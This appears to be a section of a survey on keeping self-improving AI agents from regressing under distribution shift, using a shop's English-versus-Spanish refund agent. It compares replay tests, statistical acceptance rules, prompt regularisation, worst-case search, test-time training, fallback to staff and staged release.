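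Changes that fix one failure often cause hidden losses elsewhere. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a program replayed earlier tasks before letting an agent keep a change. Of the 383 changes it rejected because of these replays, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged behaviour the agent was supposed to keep. Performance also declined as individually approved rules accumulated, which is a reason to compare each version with the original as well as the previous one.

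Stricter statistical tests can prevent harm mainly by leaving the agent unchanged. In the experiments in *PACE*, keeping every change that raised the measured score meant accepting 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100 percent of which were not real improvements. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points on held-out tasks. The statistical tests accepted fewer than one change per run, and held-out accuracy did not change. *SAGE* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing the versions before and after a change task by task and counting losses more heavily than wins. It helped most on tasks where the ordinary test let through the most regressions, and made little difference elsewhere.

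### How many Spanish tasks a test needs

Suppose the shop wants to catch a fall in Spanish success from 60 to 55 percent. It runs both versions on the same n Spanish tasks. Let b be the share of tasks that only the old version solves and c the share that only the new version solves, so the loss is b − c. If the shop is willing to reject 5 percent of updates that do no harm in Spanish, and wants to catch a 5-point loss 80 percent of the time, it needs approximately

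n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. The result depends heavily on how many tasks change outcome.

| Only the old version succeeds (%) | Only the new version succeeds (%) | Spanish tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | about 120 |
| 10 | 5 | about 365 |
| 15 | 10 | about 610 |

If the shop tested the two versions on different messages, it would need about 1,200 messages for each version, because some of the difference in results would come from one set being harder.

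Using the 20 Spanish messages among its 200 earlier ones, the shop would catch the loss only about one time in seven at the middle row's rates. It could instead accept an update only when the data rule out a 5-point loss, but with the same 20 messages, this rule would block about six out of seven harmless updates.

Hamm and Zhang's guarantee requires far more data because it has to hold whatever the scores are. With two languages and a 5 percent chance of error, reducing 2ε to 5 points for a single decision takes about 4,060 messages in each language. They also show that a loop can reuse a test set for many decisions if it receives only a pass or fail result for each update. If it also receives the scores or the failed messages, it can start fitting them.

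Each added language needs its own tasks, because dividing a fixed total among more languages can leave too few tasks in each to detect a gain. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared prompts on a test of whether one sentence contradicts another and at first found 17 significant gains. When they split the same examples into ten random groups, the margins of error widened and none of the gains remained significant, although the size of the effect had not changed.

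### Tests taken from the agent's own history

A shop can also build its tests from tasks that the agent has already handled. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches about eight tests to each of an agent's stored skills. Some check the answer, and others check that the agent took a necessary step or avoided an earlier mistake. A shop's test might require the agent to look up the delivery date before refusing a refund.

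When the agent proposes a new version of a skill, the program runs these tests. It accepts the new version if all the tests pass and keeps the old one if many critical tests fail. Otherwise, it returns the failures to the agent for up to three repairs and runs the same tests again. In one comparison, 9 percent of the repaired versions that passed were harmful, compared with 24 percent when the program wrote new tests to suit each repair.

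Across 12 combinations of benchmark and improvement method, adding the tests raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points. It also lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points and increased the running cost by about 14 percent. After an accepted update, an old task lost reward 4.0 percent of the time if it resembled a stored test and 18 percent of the time if it didn't.

All the tasks were in English. For a shop that has never handled a Spanish message, every Spanish task belongs to the less protected group. Old tests can also block correct updates when the right answer changes. For example, a test that requires the agent to refuse a refund on day 40 would block a correct update for a country with a 60-day limit. Yi and colleagues saw the same problem when they deliberately stored wrong answers as correct. The tests then blocked 31 percent of correct repairs. This fell to 8 percent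 once the program could retire a test that contradicted a known right answer.

### Shorter prompts with broader rules

Acceptance tests judge a change after the loop has made it. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, try to make the changes themselves carry over better. Programs such as TextGrad improve a prompt by having a language model criticise failed answers and then rewrite the prompt. The prompts tend to grow longer and fill up with rules that fit only a few practice examples. Fu and colleagues define the waste in a prompt as

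inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope),

where the scope of a rule runs from 0 to 1 and describes how relevant the rule is, on average, to the inputs that the prompt should handle.

Suppose the task is to count the objects in a list. The rule "List each item one by one before counting" has a scope of 1, so a 40-token prompt with only this rule has an inefficiency of 0. Now the program adds ten 20-token rules, such as "Count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits", that each apply to 2 percent of questions. The average scope falls to 0.11 and the inefficiency rises to about 214.

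TextReg never calculates this number, because nobody can measure scope directly. It uses a language model's judgement in three steps:

1. It filters the criticism. After a mistake about tomatoes, the critic may propose the tomato rule. The program checks whether the proposal depends on details of that one question and whether similar advice has come up before. It discards the tomato rule as a patch for a single case, but keeps the advice to list every item.
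2. It inspects the rewritten prompt. If the tomato rule has slipped in anyway, the program asks for something more general, and if the prompt has grown by more than 20 percent, it asks for a shorter one.
3. It combines the two demands. The correction comes first, and the requests for brevity and breadth affect only how the prompt expresses it. A necessary rule can therefore stay even if it is long or narrow.

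Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. In some puzzles the task was to work out the order of the objects, and in others it was to work out where each object ended up after a series of swaps. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models, none of which was used in the tuning.

| Test puzzles | Simple step-by-step prompt (%) | TextGrad (%) | TextGrad with as many calls as TextReg (%) | TextReg (%) |
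|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Order, seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

TextReg's largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 percentage points, for the model Phi-3.5 on five-object order puzzles. Much of that gain came from TextGrad's prompt doing worse than the simple prompt, with 46.1 percent against 57.0. TextReg scored 57.9 percent. On the swap puzzles, TextReg beat the simple prompt by about 12 points on average.

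Each TextReg run made 174 calls to the model that rewrites prompts and cost $0.98, compared with 84 calls and $0.63 for TextGrad. When TextGrad had a similar number of calls, TextReg's average lead shrank to between 0.5 and 5.4 points. On the three-object puzzles themselves, TextReg scored about 2 points lower than TextGrad. The tradeoff may be worthwhile only for a shop that expects new kinds of messages.

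Shorter prompts alone don't explain the results. REVOLVE, a competing method, ended with shorter prompts than TextReg (131 tokens versus 160), but on two of the models it scored lower on the seven-object puzzles (43.9 percent versus 47.0). TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 42.0 to 39.8 percent.

All of these tasks were in English. TextReg might well miss the shop's keyword rule, which applies to most English refund requests and would come up repeatedly during practice. The rule would look broad to a model that evaluates it only against English messages.

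### Preparing for the worst nearby case

Another kind of search looks for the prompt with the best score in the worst case. It chooses the prompt v that maximises

the lowest average score of v over all distributions Q within a distance r of the source.

*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) applied this idea to an existing program that searches for instructions. At each step, the program gives more weight, within a fixed limit, to the tasks where it predicts a candidate instruction will do badly, then picks the candidate that does best under those weights.

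Average accuracy over 32 tasks rose from 71.9 to 75.6 percent with the same number of queries. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight and fell on six, including an 11-point drop on finding antonyms. The lowest score on any task was 15 percent with both methods. Li also reports that accuracy on making sentences more formal rose from 63 to 68 percent on the ordinary test and from 61.3 to between 85 and 90 percent on a shifted test, but doesn't describe how the two tests differ.

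In the shop example, distance is the change in the share of Spanish messages. That share is 10 percent in the source and r is 10 percentage points, so the worst case in the search is 20 percent. At that share, the update that helps English and harms Spanish scores 75 percent, and the original agent scores 68. The search therefore selects the update, even though it lowers the overall score once more than two thirds of the messages are in Spanish. For the search to reject the update, the shop would have had to expect a very large shift and set r above 57 points.

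If the source has no Spanish messages, even a large r doesn't help, because the program can only reweight tasks it already has. Adding a few Spanish messages would let the program give them more weight, though it might overfit to so few examples.

Noise causes the same trouble in searches over groups as in acceptance tests. When Marchenko and Somov compared 36 prompts for recognising toxic comments, the best one raised the worst group's score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that luck alone would give on average when picking the best of 36 equally good prompts. The worst-group score can also understate a real gain. On comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points, but German then became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Four gains for the initially worst group were statistically significant,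 but none held when the researchers used the same prompts with two other models, so the shop would have to repeat its Spanish tests whenever it changed the backbone.

*Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) describes a way for a developer to use several good existing prompts instead of searching for new ones. The method assigns each input to one of these prompts at random, with weights that raise the worst group's quality while leaving the average nearly unchanged.

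### Learning from the input at hand

An agent that adapts to each message as it arrives doesn't need to predict what customers will send. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with a small model on four sets of tool-use tasks. If the model's confidence levels in its two most likely tool calls are too close, the model writes one similar request and answers it. The program trains a small set of added weights on that example, the model answers the original request, and the program then restores the old weights.

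Average accuracy rose from 54.7 to 60.1 percent. On one of the four sets, a model with 1.5 billion weights gained 5.8 points and one with 7 billion gained 3.0. An uncertain request took 7.3 seconds instead of 1.8. This excludes the time to save and load the model, which the researchers say can be substantial.

The trial did not test the method under a real shift, because the agent had not first improved on one kind of task and then moved to another. Acikgoz and colleagues use the term out-of-distribution for the data on which they trained a competing model. Their comparison shows that practice resembling the test can work better than practice on other data, but not that the method preserves gains that would otherwise be lost when the inputs change.

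The method could help with a Spanish message if the model can already write a similar message in Spanish and answer it correctly. As Acikgoz and colleagues point out, the method can't supply a fact that the model lacks. A model that hasn't learned the 60-day limit may write a practice case with a 30-day limit and become more confident in the wrong answer. Because the program discards the added weights each time, the agent is no better prepared for the next Spanish message.

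### Detection and fallback

The shop could also use the uncertainty check to send uncertain cases to a person. On 294 test requests, it flagged 96 percent of the model's errors, but also 53 percent of its correct answers. If these rates held for 1,000 Spanish messages, of which the agent would get 450 wrong, the check would send about 724 to staff. The agent would get 18 of the remaining 276 wrong, or 6.5 percent. A less sensitive setting flagged 42 percent of errors and 9 percent of correct answers. It would send about 239 messages to staff, and the agent would get 34 percent of the rest wrong.

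Confidence is a poor signal for detecting errors that the agent makes confidently. The keyword rule sends its polite acknowledgement before the backbone has processed the message, so there is no uncertainty to measure. A simple program that identifies the language of each message would be better at detecting a change of language, but it would not flag a customer who writes in English and comes from a country with a different refund law.

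After detecting a Spanish message, the shop must decide who should handle it. In the four cases set out at the start, going back to the agent's earlier version would have effects on the Spanish score ranging from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 6. The shop therefore can't choose well between the two versions without testing both in Spanish. Until it has done so, staff are the safer choice if some of them read Spanish.

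Fallback also comes too late for some mistakes, since restoring an earlier version doesn't recover a refund that the agent has already paid. Yi and colleagues' tests were also much worse at recognising harmful updates when the agent's actions were irreversible. They scored 0.61, compared with 0.90 in the main audit (a perfect score is 1).

### Staged release

The shop can limit the damage by first giving the update to only some Spanish-speaking customers and tracking results separately for each language. Cursor made a similar comparison, but the shop's would include a score for every group.

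Suppose 50 Spanish messages arrive each day. If the shop sends half to each version, it needs about 48 days to collect the 1,200 messages per version required to detect a 5-point loss. If it sends only a tenth to the new version, it needs about 136 days, but only about 680 customers deal with that version instead of 1,200. A larger loss would take less time to detect.

Running both versions on every message but sending only the old version's reply would cut the wait to about a week, since 365 messages would be enough at the rates in the middle row of the earlier table. Someone would have to judge both replies, and the method works only for the first reply, because the customer's next message responds to what the old version wrote.

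A developer who checks the results every day and stops at the first good one will often be misled by chance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses error limits that remain valid however often the developer checks, and widens them to account for how an update changes later inputs. The paper does not prove that the combined procedure is safe when the agent proposes its own changes.

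### What each remedy must know in advance

| Remedy | What the shop needs to know or have beforehand | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test on the average | Tasks in the same proportions as future messages | A small group does worse |
| Limit for every language | The languages, and several hundred tasks in each | A group that nobody listed does worse |
| Tests from the agent's history | Past tasks only | New kinds of message, or old rules that no longer apply |
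| TextReg | A rough idea of where a rule should apply | A rule looks broad in English and fails in Spanish |
| Worst-case search | Some tasks of every kind, and a limit on how far their shares can move | The shift goes beyond the limit |
| Training on each uncertain input | Nothing about the inputs, if the backbone has the necessary knowledge | The model practises its own mistake |
| Detection and fallback | Which differences to look for, and who handles them better | The difference is invisible in the message |
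| Staged release | A way to score live results in each language | The first customers bear the loss |

Practice on Spanish cases also requires Spanish data in advance. Selecting updates on varied tasks, as AIDE² did, doesn't require it, and neither does adding irrelevant text during training. But the shop can't use either method to find out whether its agent works in Spanish.

A shop that has no Spanish messages yet could have staff answer the first 365 it receives. At 50 a day, that would take just over a week. The shop could then use the staff's answers as a first test set for comparing the two versions of its agent.
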